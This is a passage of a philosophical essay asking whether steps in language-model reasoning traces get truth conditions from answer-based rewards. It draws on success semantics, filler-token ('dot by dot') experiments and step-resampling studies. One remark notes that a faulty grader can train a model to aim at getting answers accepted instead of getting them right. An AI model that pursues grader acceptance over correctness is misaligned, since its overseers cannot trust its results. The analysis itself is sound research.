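Deleting, changing and resampling the middle case of Trace A, where x lies between 1 and 4 and the expression equals 3, could give different results. If we delete it, the other two cases still show that the expression is greater than 3 on both sides of the interval, and a model could easily guess the answer from that. If we change its result from 3 to 4, the model may well answer 4. If we cut the trace just before it and resample, a competent model will do the same calculation almost every time, so the step advantage will be close to zero.

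Du and colleagues accept this last result as a feature of their measure. A logically necessary step can have no advantage, because the model was bound to write it or something equivalent. They also derive a step's advantage compared only with different steps. Suppose a model writes a certain calculation 95% of the time and then succeeds in 98% of attempts, but succeeds in only 18% when it writes something else. Then V = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.94, and the step advantage is 0.98 − 0.94 = 0.04. Compared only with the alternatives, the advantage is 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80. In general, the second advantage is the first divided by the probability of writing something else, here 0.04/0.05. Du and colleagues didn't measure the second advantage, because it is hard to decide whether two differently worded steps are equivalent.

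The effect of corrupting a step also depends on how well the model recovers from errors. If the model notices a wrong number and fixes it, the corrupted step will seem unimportant even though the original contributed to the answer. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) tested recovery directly by starting the model's solution with a single flawed step and letting the model continue. In one example, the flawed step gives each interior angle of a regular n-sided polygon as 180n/(n − 2) degrees, when the right formula is 180(n − 2)/n. For a heptagon the wrong formula gives 252 degrees, which is impossible for a regular polygon, so an attentive solver could catch the error.

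Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. After training on ordinary problems, the model solved 41% of a test set of 100 ordinary problems, but only 19% of 100 problems that began with a flawed step. A second version, trained on a mixture of clean and flawed openings, also solved 41% of the ordinary problems and 24% of the flawed ones. The untrained model solved 20% of the flawed ones. Each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the differences among the three scores on flawed problems could easily be chance. The 22-point gap between the first model's scores on ordinary and flawed problems is much clearer evidence that a flawed step reduces accuracy.

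Training on final answers could still plausibly teach a model to correct its errors without anyone marking the corrections, because when the opening of a response is wrong, the reward favours responses that abandon it. A false step would then lower the value of a prefix by less, because the model would be better at recovering from it.

### When the steps are dots

A trace can also help when its words contribute nothing. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a 34-million-parameter model on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of short digit strings, the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On lists of twelve strings, a model that answered immediately was right 66% of the time, little better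 than guessing, while a model that first processed a row of dots was right 100% of the time.

Each dot gives the network another position where it can compute. One layer can add a different pair of strings at every dot, and the next can check whether the list contains a third string that completes the sum. But the model learned to do this only when half of its training examples had the pair sums written out. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than when it answered immediately. Written chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use dots either. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots on ordinary benchmarks.

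Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. On sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, it rose only from 21% to 24%. Kimi K2 also improved, but Qwen 3 480B gained a little on one task and nothing on addition. Orderly fillers all helped about equally, and scrambled sequences helped less.

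Brauer and colleagues then examined the activations at the filler positions. They translated each activation into the words it makes more likely, used a language model to choose among these candidates, and recovered the intermediate values 82 to 94% of the time. In the two-fact sums, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the total was missing.

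They also took the stored activations at the dots from one problem and inserted them into another. On the single-fact questions, the first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the second problem's candidate answers, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases. The activations at the dots therefore affect the answer, but this alone doesn't show whether they represent the numbers.

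The dots don't reproduce everything that written working does. On the systems of equations, the activations at the dots looked like the model's usual calculation for an immediate answer, spread over more positions. With written working, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down.

There are also limits to what dots can compute. Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. For a simplified type of transformer, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of dots needed to solve it grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the string, while a written chain only has to be about as long as the string. Each step of a written chain can record whether the count so far is odd or even, and the next step can start from that record, but the dots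 themselves contain no such record.

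## How could a step get its truth condition from the success of the answer?

The entries in a written chain for parity count as a record because each can be right or wrong about the string. To explain how a belief can be right or wrong, some philosophers say that it gets its truth condition from the circumstances in which actions based on it succeed. Training on final answers rewards success, so a theory of this kind is the most direct way to argue that steps get content from helping a model reach right answers.

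### Ramsey's chicken

In his contribution to *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), Frank Ramsey considers a chicken that won't eat a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. We might say the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, although we have only its behaviour to go on. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey suggests that this makes the behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. More generally, if p is necessary and sufficient for certain actions to be useful, those actions amount to a belief that p, and the belief is true if p.

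Ramsey then set this kind of belief aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words. He connected these beliefs with action too, holding that beliefs matter because of their causes and especially their effects. At the end of his paper, he was certain of nothing more definite than that the meaning of a sentence depends on the actions to which asserting it would lead, or more vaguely on its possible causes and effects. The steps of a trace are sentences, so the chicken example doesn't establish how they get their truth conditions.

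J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990, under the name success semantics. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) quotes Whyte's formula, in which a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the belief will combine with any desire to cause an action that fulfils that desire. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* (Dokic and Engel, 2004) calls a close variant Ramsey's Principle. In this version, a belief's truth conditions are the conditions that guarantee the success of an action based on it, whatever desire motivates the action.

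The principle has to cover any desire, because one belief can serve many goals. Someone who believes that there is water in a flask may drink the water, pour it on a dry plant or use it to put out a small fire. Success is different in each case, but all three require water in the flask. Dokic and Engel therefore identify the truth condition with the state of the world that guarantees success across all the goals, including goals the person never pursues. They also stress that the principle explains how a belief comes to have a truth condition. It doesn't define truth, and whether the condition holds is a further matter.

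The principle covers only full beliefs. A belief held with 50% confidence gets its content from what would make actions succeed if the person fully believed it. A hedged step such as "perhaps the minimum is at the midpoint" would then have the same truth condition as "the minimum is at the midpoint", but the model would be less committed to it.

### The trace as a set of beliefs

To apply the principle to a trace, we can treat writing the final answer as the action, a right answer as the aim, and the steps as the beliefs on which the model acts. If a model works out 4 − 1 = 3 immediately and then writes Trace A without using it, its answer isn't based on the case split, so the success of the answer can't give the case split any content. The same is true of an idle step that the model would also ignore in every other response.

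It may seem strange to credit a model with an aim, and success semantics has difficulty explaining aims in general. It explains the content of beliefs through the fulfilment of desires, so it must explain what desires are for without appealing to beliefs. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, describes Whyte's solution, on which a simple desire is for whatever would end its influence on the agent and, in doing so, reinforce the behaviour that led there. Shojaeenejad objects that fake chocolate with the right taste and crunch could do this for a desire for real chocolate, and starts instead from desires for tastes and other experiences.

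With a trained model, we can take the aim from the marking program, because we can state the program's standard without mentioning what any step means. This avoids the circularity, but marking errors raise the same problem as the fake chocolate. If the program accepts certain wrong answers, training reinforces them too, and the aim starts to look like getting an answer accepted rather than getting it right.

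We can learn very little about the steps from a single problem. Traces A, B and C, and a row of dots followed by "3", all succeed under the same condition, that the least value of |x−1| + |x−4| is 3. To learn about the midpoint lemma, we have to look at other problems and questions where the model uses it.

### Two sign errors that cancel

The first objection is that no belief guarantees success on its own, and the standard reply is also that we need to compare uses. Nanay quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who points out that someone who has grasped a fact correctly may still have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that misdirects the action. Someone who rightly believes that there are cookies in the cupboard won't get any if she is wrong about where the kitchen is.

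Whyte and others reply that the success of an action gives the truth condition of the whole set of beliefs behind it. Each belief also belongs to other sets, which lead to other actions, so we can find what it contributes by comparing the sets. Nanay likens this to solving simultaneous equations. If belief B₁ combines with B₂ and B₃ to produce one action, and with B₄ and B₅ to produce another, the content of B₁ has to fit both.

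Deriving a step's truth condition from the success of the answer works surprisingly well on a trace with two mistakes that cancel. A model is told that a town's temperature has been falling by 3 degrees an hour and is asked how the temperature two hours ago compares with the temperature now. If we count rises as positive and measure time forwards from now, the rate is −3, the time is −2, and (−3) × (−2) = +6, so it was 6 degrees warmer. The model writes "rate = +3" and "time = +2", multiplies them, and also answers "6 degrees warmer", so an outcome reward gives it full marks.

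Let r be the true rate and t the true time. The model's answer succeeds if r × t = 6. This condition holds even though both steps are wrong, because it constrains only the product. Suppose the same model is then asked how the temperature five hours from now will compare if the trend continues. If it uses its rate of +3 again, it will answer "15 degrees warmer", which succeeds only if 5r = 15, so r = 3. Substituting this into r × t = 6 gives t = 2. The steps' truth conditions are therefore that the rate is +3 and that the time is +2. Under this theory both steps are false, even though the trace earned full reward.

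Another model might write the same two lines because it always counts falls as positive and measures time backwards. Asked the second question, about the next five hours, it would multiply 3 by −5 and correctly answer "15 degrees colder". Its "+3" would be true, since it would stand for a fall of 3 degrees an hour. The two models respond identically to the original question, so only the second question distinguishes the model that made two mistakes from the one with an unusual convention.

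Some problems can be answered correctly whatever value a step gives. In 119 traces from the iGSM experiments, for example, a later multiplication by zero erased the mistake, so we can't learn what the faulty step represents from the fact that the answer was right.

### Right answers by luck

An action based on false beliefs can succeed by luck if the errors cancel out. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, gives the example of someone who wants to catch the four o'clock train but thinks it leaves at five. His watch is an hour fast, so he arrives in time.

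Whyte, and Dokic and Engel, reply that any one action based on a belief may succeed by luck, but the belief must be true for all the actions that could follow from it to succeed. The man with the fast watch would miss the train if he went by the station clock. Likewise, the model that wrongly explained why a mute lowers a violin's resonance frequency still got the right answer. But if it used the same reason, that a smaller amplitude means a lower frequency, to predict what happens when the player plays more softly, it would be wrong.

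This reply distinguishes the success that determines a step's content from the success that training rewards. Training rewards every right answer on a finite sample of problems, including answers that are right by luck. The truth condition of a step depends on everything the model would do with it, including how it would answer questions nobody has asked. An outcome reward can therefore reinforce a false step indefinitely without making it true, as long as the model would also use the step in cases where it leads to a wrong answer.

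### Obstacles that nobody foresaw

Truth may not be sufficient for success either. In 1994 the philosopher Robert Brandom argued that ignorance threatens success as much as error does. A person with no false beliefs may correctly believe that she poured water into her flask and still stay thirsty, because she doesn't know that the flask has a hole in it.

Whyte's answer was that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. In the flask case that belief is false, so a false belief does explain the failure. Nanay thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the extra belief is one we need in order to be motivated to act, there may be no such belief, because it is enough not to believe that there is an obstacle, and people also act when they think they have only a chance of succeeding. But if we define the extra belief as whatever, added to the others, guarantees success, the principle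 is true by definition. Brandom had similarly complained that a belief of the form "if my other beliefs are true, this will work" secures success whatever the other beliefs are about.

Dokic and Engel offer another solution. Someone who lifts a glass is in a position to know, by lifting it, that it wasn't glued to the table. Her knowledge is implicit in the sense that she needn't have thought about glue beforehand. González de Prado Salas replies that the account supplies such knowledge only when the action succeeds. The principle requires a false belief when the action fails, and someone who tugs at a glued glass is in no position to conclude that it isn't glued.

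González de Prado Salas accepts Whyte's point that we might learn something by comparing applications of the principle, even if each one becomes trivial once we add a belief that there are no obstacles. But he objects that the comparison may never isolate the belief's truth condition. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling might use it to cook pasta, which fails if the pasta is rotten, or to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C, which fails if the water is very salty. Comparing the two actions removes rotten pasta and salt from the truth condition, but very low air pressure or someone knocking over the pot would spoil both. We can add more actions, but they may always share another obstacle. The belief also disposes the person to do only a limited number of things, which may be too few to rule out every obstacle. He concludes that this holism undermines success semantics in general.

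Brandom's argument depends on an unlimited supply of obstacles. A mathematics problem with a fixed answer has far fewer, because outside events such as a gust of wind cannot change the least value of an expression. The closest thing to the ignorance he describes is an overlooked case. If we add 3|x| to the expression in Trace C, every line about the two cases the trace covers remains true with the new values, but the model answers 6 when the least value is 5. However, it reaches that answer through a false line, "the least value is 6". Answering a mathematics question means asserting something, so a wrong answer normally comes with a false conclusion just before it.

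Truth then does guarantee success, because the last line states the answer. If "the least value is 3" is true, the answer "3" is right whatever the earlier lines mean, which should worry a defender of the theory. This last line plays the same role as Whyte's extra belief, and Brandom's complaint applies to it. Only comparison with other problems can give the earlier steps any content of their own.

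Three obstacles remain. The first is the length limit. A model might correctly split a problem into forty cases that need 150 tokens each, or 6,000 in total, but be cut off at 4,000. Every step is true, but the reward is 0. The second is a faulty grader, which might reject "6/2" because the reference answer is "3", or have the wrong reference answer. The third is a slip at the end, when the model concludes that the least value is 3 but writes 8 as its final answer. An earlier slip is less of a problem because it shows up as a false step, which the comparison of sets can deal with.

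We can exclude all three by considering only responses that finish, whose final answer matches their conclusion, and whose grader accepts all and only right answers. González de Prado Salas requires anyone who appeals to normal conditions to specify them without assuming the contents the theory is supposed to explain. These conditions meet this requirement because none of them mentions what a step is about. Someone could still imagine a hardware fault that occurs whenever the word "midpoint" appears, but the list of possible interferences is far less open-ended than it is for a person with a flask. For a trace, the limited range of actions is the more serious part of his objection, since a model may use a particular lemma for only one kind of question.

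### Explaining success instead of guaranteeing it

González de Prado Salas also discusses Blackburn's version of the theory, which drops the guarantee that acting on a true belief succeeds. For Blackburn, non-accidental success requires truth, but an action based on a true belief can still fail, for example because the flask has a hole in it. He also applies the theory to parts of sentences. A term "a" refers to a thing if actions based on sentences containing "a" typically succeed, when they do, at least partly because of something about that thing.

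Working with terms suits traces because a model may write a particular lemma only once, but it uses "midpoint" and "least value" in thousands of problems, which gives many successes to explain. In Trace B, the answer is right partly because 2.5 is where the expression has its least value. On Blackburn's account, that is some evidence that "midpoint" refers to the midpoint. His formula is much less help with "only", the word that makes the lemma false, because "only" doesn't refer to a thing.

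González de Prado Salas doubts that the obstacles have been overcome. A bird's success in catching an insect also depends on the state of the air. An ordinary explanation wouldn't mention the air, but a student of aerodynamics would, so excluding it for that reason makes content depend on the explainer's interests. He also asks how we could tell typical success from accidental success without already knowing what the bird represents. He doesn't claim that these points are decisive.

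The first difficulty also arises in mathematics. We could explain the success of Trace B by the fact that 2.5 is the midpoint of 1 and 4, or by the fact that it lies somewhere between them. The second explanation is more general, because 2 or 3.7 would also have worked. If we prefer it, "midpoint" in this trace might refer only to some point between 1 and 4. Problems with other numbers wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, since the midpoint always lies between the two points. Asking the model for the midpoint itself would help.

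The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that theories like these link content to success too closely for content to explain success. If a step is true because it leads to right answers, "the answer was right because the steps were true" sounds empty. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* replies that attributions of content can still make good explanations available, precisely because of this link. The temperature example suggests how. Questions about future temperatures fix what the model means by its rate, and whether that rate is true can then explain how the model does on a new question, whose answer had no part in fixing the content.

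### The last thing before the answer

Bence Nanay also gives up the guarantee, and he narrows the theory. He thinks Ramsey was right to apply it only to simple states, and he restricts it to the immediate mental antecedents of action, which he calls pragmatic representations. Before someone grasps an apple, for instance, this kind of state represents the apple's position, size and weight and guides her hand. If the representation is correct, she is more likely to succeed, but she could still fail, for example if the apple exploded when she touched it.

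Nanay requires a pragmatic representation to raise the chance of success whatever else is in the agent's mind, including her mistakes. A belief that the cookies are in the cupboard raises the chance of getting them only if her other beliefs are suitable, which he calls the weak sense of raising a probability. His stronger requirement answers the objection about sets of beliefs. The unforeseen obstacle is not a problem either, because the representation only has to make success more likely, not guarantee it.

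The midpoint lemma in a trace raises the probability of a right answer only in the weak sense. If the model goes on to write 1.5 + 1.5 = 4, it will give a wrong answer even on a problem where the lemma is true. But if the conclusion, "so the least value is 3", is true, the answer based on it is likely to be right whatever came before. So at most the last steps of a trace could get their truth conditions from the success of the answer, and on a strict reading only the conclusion does.

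Even the conclusion may not be the kind of thing that gets its truth condition from success. Nanay argues that pragmatic representations aren't beliefs. People who put on goggles that shift everything to the left miss when they throw a basketball, and learn to compensate. When they take the goggles off, they miss again for a while. Their beliefs about the basket stay the same throughout, but the state that guides the throw changes. In a language model, the counterpart of that state may be the activation pattern when the model starts to write its answer, which could differ from the conclusion in the text. Nanay also leaves mental actions aside, so his account doesn't obviously extend to reasoning.

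To give the middle steps truth conditions, we could count each step as an action prompted by the step before it, but we would then need a standard of success for writing a step. If the standard is a correct final answer, success also depends on the later steps, so the increase in the chance of success is again weak. If the standard is that the new step be true or valid, we have assumed the truth conditions we wanted to explain.

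Nanay's comparison resembles the step advantage, which compares the chance of success after a given step with the chance after whatever the model would normally write there. But Nanay compares the chance of success when the representation is correct with the chance when it is incorrect. A false lemma can have a positive step advantage, as the midpoint lemma did (+0.4) in the invented example. To estimate Nanay's quantity, we would have to put the same step into different problems, some where it is true and some where it is false, and compare how often the model succeeds. The resampling experiments on Qwen3 didn't do this.

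Nanay's narrower theory also has trouble saying which condition is the content. González de Prado Salas imagines a frog that represents a fly at a certain spot and shoots its tongue there. The shot is more likely to succeed if the fly is at that spot, but also if the fly is in the right half of the frog's view, or in the same hemisphere of the Earth as the frog. Choosing the condition that raises the chance most doesn't help, because the chance is even higher if the fly is at that spot and there is no wind and no falling leaf in the way. The same problem arises for a reasoning trace. "The least value is below 10" and "the least value is odd" both make the answer "3" more likely to be right. If success means being marked right, "the least value is 3 and the grader works" raises the chance of success more than "the least value is 3" does.

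Shojaeenejad combines the two approaches by starting with whole sets of beliefs, as Whyte does, and requiring only that their accuracy raise the probability of success. The middle steps of a trace would then count again as members of the set, but each step's own content would still have to come from comparisons between sets.

### What becomes of the midpoint lemma

Trace B shows how much we can learn from such comparisons. Its lemma was that |x−1| + |x−4| has its minimum only at 2.5. A model that relies on this lemma could be asked several questions about the same expression. It is odd to talk about conditions here, because mathematical facts couldn't have been otherwise, but we can still write down what would have to be true for each answer to be right.

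| Question | Answer from the lemma | What makes the answer right |
|---|---|---|
| What is the least value? | The value at 2.5, which is 3 | The least value occurs at 2.5 |
| Name one x that gives it. | 2.5 | The least value occurs at 2.5 |
| How many whole numbers give it? | None | No whole number gives the least value |
| Which values of x give it? | 2.5 alone | 2.5 gives the least value and no other x does |

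A model that is asked only the first two kinds of question always succeeds, and nothing in its behaviour depends on the word "only" in its lemma. On this theory, the lemma's truth condition is therefore that the least value occurs at 2.5, so the lemma is true, although an English reader would call the sentence false. If the model would also answer "none" to the third question and "2.5 alone" to the fourth, both answers would be wrong, because every x from 1 to 4 gives the least value. Its use of the lemma would then depend on 2.5 being the only such point, so the lemma would be false.

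Even then, the result depends on what we mean by a common condition. González de Prado Salas quotes Dokic and Engel's formula, on which a belief's truth condition is what stays the same across all the sets to which it belongs. If that means whatever every successful use requires, "only" drops out again, because the first two questions don't require it. If it means whatever would be enough for all the uses together, "only" stays in, but the condition must also rule out every obstacle that affects just one use, such as a grader for the fourth question that insists on interval notation. The first reading leaves such obstacles out, but the second seems better for mathematics because it preserves content, and we can exclude the main obstacles beforehand by considering only responses that finish and are marked correctly.

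Success semantics can therefore give even a false middle step a truth condition, but only if the model would use the step beyond the current problem. Researchers could test this by starting a response to the third question with the lemma, letting the model continue many times, and counting how often it answers "none". If it usually answers "four", the result is harder to interpret, because the model may never have relied on the word "only", or may have relied on it until the new question made it check.

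## What condition could a lemma, a case split or a supposition have?

We got the midpoint lemma's truth condition by comparing the right and wrong answers that a model would base on it. Other kinds of step behave differently. A correct lemma never leads to a wrong answer by itself, and a proof by contradiction that supposes √2 is a fraction succeeds because the supposition is false. We therefore have to ask what condition each kind of step could get from success.

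### Results about the problem at hand

Many steps record a fact about a single problem, such as "a marsh has 21 manatees" in the iGSM example. The same line is true in some problems and false in others, so a researcher could write it into many problems and see when the answers are correct.

In that example, a marsh has 3 + w manatees, each with 3 + w salivary glands and w ilea, where w is 18. The question asks for the number of organs in a marsh, modulo 23. Suppose we vary w from 0 to 22, start every trace with "a marsh has 21 manatees", and let a model that makes no other mistakes use 21 wherever it needs 3 + w. The model's answer is 21 × (21 + w), and the right answer is (3 + w) × (3 + 2w). These agree when w = 18, where the opening line is true, and when w = 11, where a marsh has 14 manatees but both formulas give 5. If the question asked for the number of manatees in a marsh instead,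 the model would be right only when w = 18.

The two questions together come close to the condition an English reader would expect. But "a marsh has 21 manatees" and "a manatee has 18 ilea" are true in exactly the same problems here, so we would have to vary the 3 as well to tell them apart.

The experiment also assumes a model that makes no other mistakes, which is harder to justify than it seems. The philosopher Hugh Mellor defended a version of success semantics on which a belief has the content P if the actions it helps to cause succeed "in their circumstances" if and only if P. Rumfitt (2016), in *Tempered Pragmatism*, asks which circumstances these are. In Mellor's example, a man who wants a cider and believes that the pub is open walks there. If the circumstances are those in which he gets a cider if and only if the pub is open, the principle is empty. If they are those in which the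 belief and desire are necessary, and together sufficient, to make him go, the principle is false. He must also believe that he has money, and he may be wrong about that and go home without a cider even though the pub is open.

Similarly, the line about manatees can lead a model to an answer whether or not the model's other lines are true. Stipulating that they are all true would assume that they have truth conditions. Comparing questions avoids this assumption only if it settles the conditions of all the lines together.

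### Lemmas that are true in every problem

These comparisons need some problems in which the step is false. There are none for the lemma that n is even whenever n² is even, because it is true of every whole number and could not have been false. According to Rumfitt, Mellor's principle covers only contingent beliefs, those that could have been either true or false. It therefore does not cover most lemmas.

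The difficulty is greatest for philosophers who identify a content with the set of possible worlds, or ways things could have been, in which it is true. The content of "it is raining" is then the set of worlds where it is raining. Soysal explains in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* that this view allows only one necessarily true proposition. A mathematical truth holds in every world, so all true lemmas have the same content, and anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 seems to believe every theorem. A false lemma holds in no world, so "the minimum occurs only at 2.5" has the same content as "2 + 2 = 5".

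Theories that start from success run into this problem. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose view Soysal sets out to repair, holds that someone who believes P is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. If P is true in every world, adding it to their other beliefs doesn't change which actions would work. Yet learning a lemma can greatly change which problems someone solves.

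One solution is to give contents a structure, so that a lemma's content is built from the contents of its parts. A lemma about even numbers then differs in content from one about primes, even though both are necessarily true. But Soysal notes that sentences that intuitively mean the same can have different structures, and so different contents. Another proposal adds impossible worlds, in which mathematical truths fail, but on the standard versions no two sentences ever have the same content. Getting the right answer doesn't determine the structure of a step's content, because a model will do the same calculations and give the same answers whether it writes "at the midpoint of a and b" or "at half of a + b".

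We could also use problems in place of possible worlds. Read as a remark about whatever expression the problem contains, "the least value occurs at the midpoint" is true of |x−1| + |x−4| and false of 2|x−1| + |x−4|, which has its least value of 3 at x = 1 and equals 4.5 at the midpoint. A model that relied on the remark in both problems would get one right and one wrong, so success could distinguish problems where the remark is true from problems where it is false. But this works only because the remark leaves out the lemma's conditions. The full lemma, "For any a and b, |x−a| + |x−b| takes its least value at the midpoint", is true in every problem.

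Stalnaker's own solution is that mathematical beliefs are about sentences. If Ola doesn't know that 5,801 is prime, she lacks the information that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses the necessary truth. This information is contingent, because the sentence could have meant something else. Critics object that ignorance of mathematics doesn't seem to be ignorance of meaning, although Soysal thinks they are mistaken. The view has a more basic problem with the steps of a trace, because it makes a lemma's content a fact about what its sentence expresses, which is what we wanted success to explain.

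The solution also credits people with too much knowledge. Suppose Ola knows that some axioms express the necessary truth, and that everything derivable from them by certain rules does too. This entails that each theorem expresses the necessary truth, so if people know whatever their knowledge entails, Ola knows every theorem. Stalnaker replies that people keep beliefs in separate compartments. Someone stuck on a crossword may fail to think of "dreamt", but would immediately agree that it is a six-letter English word ending in "mt". Soysal objects that Ola might have all the axioms and rules written in front of her while she looks for a proof, so it is implausible that she keeps them in separate compartments.

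Soysal instead argues that knowing a mathematical truth requires an ability as well as information. Ola must have an algorithm that reliably outputs "true" when she has to judge the sentence, within some limit on time, attention or other resources. Belief doesn't require the algorithm to be reliable. This account suits reasoning models because we can set the limit in tokens. A model that needs 400 tokens of working to confirm the midpoint lemma might know it under a limit of 1,000 tokens but not under a limit of 50. We could use the account to find out which sentences a model believes only if we already knew what the sentences meant.

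### Lemmas as rules

Ramsey eventually gave up the idea that a general belief is a proposition with a truth condition in the strict sense. His 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality* treats laws as rules for judging, of the form "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), he thought of a belief as a map by which we steer, and nobody can steer by an infinite map. He also held that we can't negate a rule for judging, but we can decline to adopt it and so disagree with someone who follows it. The mathematician Hermann Weyl had already described universal statements in arithmetic as instructions for judgements, and Ramsey agreed with him in two of his last papers, so it is reasonable to extend the idea to lemmas.

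On this reading, a model that accepts the lemma about even squares is ready to treat n as even whenever it has established that n² is even. Two true lemmas can differ because they are different rules, and we can test these rules on particular numbers instead of possible worlds. For example, the rule "if n² is divisible by 4, so is n" works for n = 4 and n = 8 but fails for n = 6, because 36 is divisible by 4 and 6 is not.

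Misak explains in *Ramsey on Candidates for Truth* that Ramsey judged such rules by whether they help us meet the future successfully, and that we can still call them true in a looser, "human" sense. In 1926 Ramsey had proposed judging a mental habit by comparing the degree of belief it produces with the proportion of cases in which it leads to truth. The divisibility rule leads to truth in half the cases where it applies, since half of all even numbers are divisible by 4. Outcome rewards also favour habits that succeed more often, but a mathematician rejects a lemma with even one exception.

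Mellor and Bradley's *Conditionals* (2020) sets a stricter standard. They hold that to believe "if P then Q" is to be disposed to infer Q from P, and that the conditional is true if and only if this inference is safe, meaning that in the situation at hand it would not lead someone from a true belief that P to a false belief that Q. Their argument starts from successful action. Someone who pays extra to fly first class believes that she will fly first if she pays and that she won't if she doesn't. If both beliefs are true, paying is the right way to get what she wants. She can't both pay and not pay, so one of the conditionals has a false antecedent, but it must still be true. They compare this with salt, which is soluble even when it is dry.

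We can apply their standard to a lemma by requiring every instance of it to be safe. The lemma about even squares then has its own truth condition, which is that no odd number has an even square.

But safety is defined in terms of truth, so "n² is even" and "n is even" need truth conditions before the rule can have one. Those truth conditions could come from success, as they do for results about particular problems, and the lemma would then depend on success indirectly. Rumfitt argues that any theory of content must use truth at some point, because we can't describe how a believer behaves without mentioning the consequences of the belief, which are what must be true if the belief is. He therefore recommends a "tempered" pragmatism, on which a statement has the truth and falsity conditions that best fit how competent speakers use it, including the consequences they draw from it.

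The standard is also too easy to meet for a single inference between mathematical truths. Mellor and Bradley accept that "if 2 + 2 = 4, 3 is prime" is true, and say it sounds odd because a speaker who asserted it would wrongly suggest that the two facts are connected. Similarly, the last inference in Trace C goes from true statements about two cases to the true conclusion that the least value is 3, so it is safe even though it is invalid. But the general habit of taking the least value in the cases written down to be the least value overall is unsafe. To find the fault, we have to know which habit the model was following, and we can't tell that from one trace.

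### Suppositions made to be refuted

The lemma about even squares is part of the classic proof that √2 is irrational. Suppose that √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even, and by the lemma p is even. If p = 2k, then 4k² = 2q², so q² = 2k² and q is even too. Then p and q have the common factor 2, which contradicts the supposition.

A model might be asked whether √N is irrational for various whole numbers N. If it always supposed that √N = p/q and then claimed a contradiction, it would be right when N is 2, 3 or 5, and wrong when N is 4, because √4 = 2/1. The supposition would lead to success exactly when √N is irrational. If that were its truth condition, it would mean the opposite of what it means in English. A more careful model would find no contradiction when N = 4 and would answer correctly for every N, so its successes wouldn't give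 the supposition any condition.

Defenders of success semantics can reply that a supposition isn't a belief. They could treat it as Dokic and Engel treat a partial belief, and give it the content it would have if the model fully believed it. A model that asserted "√2 = p/q" would answer "rational", which would be right if and only if √2 were rational. That is the condition the sentence has in English. But the supposition gets this condition from assertions, so the reply works only if the model uses the words the same way in both.

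We would also need to distinguish supposing from asserting. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite defined belief partly as a disposition to act as if something were true. Rumfitt objects that people who are pretending act that way too, whereas a belief must also respond to evidence. Likewise, a model working out the consequences of √2 = p/q proceeds as if the equation were true. But supposing it, unlike asserting it, requires no evidence, so we can't tell the two apart by looking only at what the step leads to.

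Mellor and Bradley would look at the conditional "if √2 = p/q in lowest terms, then p and q have a common factor", which connects the supposition with its result. False suppositions are generally no problem, because an inference can be safe even if its starting point is false. But √2 could not have been rational, so nobody can have a true belief that it is, and no inference from that belief can lead from truth to falsehood. Every conditional that starts from it is therefore true on their account, including "if √2 = p/q, then 3 is not prime", so a botched refutation meets their standard just as a sound one does.

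They accept this consequence and consider a different puzzle about proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no greatest prime, we assume there is one and show that there must then be a greater one. But believing P can't make anyone believe not-P at the same time. Mellor and Bradley answer that accepting "if P then not-P" can only make us give up P, which is the purpose of the proof.

This answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that to believe a conditional is to be disposed to infer its consequent. Rumfitt gives an example against a similar view. If someone showed him a formal refutation of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, he could accept "if Goldbach's conjecture is true, then 0 = 1", but he would still be unwilling to accept that 0 = 1 on that supposition. In such cases, accepting the conditional seems to involve a disposition to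 reject its antecedent instead.

We can still distinguish good refutations from bad ones by looking at the rules behind each line, because many of these rules also apply to things that exist. For example, "if n² is even, so is n" holds for n = 6, since 36 and 6 are both even. If a model had used "if n² is even, n is odd" instead, the same example would show that the rule is wrong. But some rules apply only to things that don't exist. A long proof may establish many properties of the smallest counterexample to a theorem before concluding that there is no counterexample. A lemma that is only about this counterexample has no instance to test it on.

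### Case splits and missing cases

A case is also a supposition, though usually one that could be true. In Trace A, the expression is "more than 3" when x is below 1 but not when x = 2, so the line's truth condition depends on the case it belongs to.

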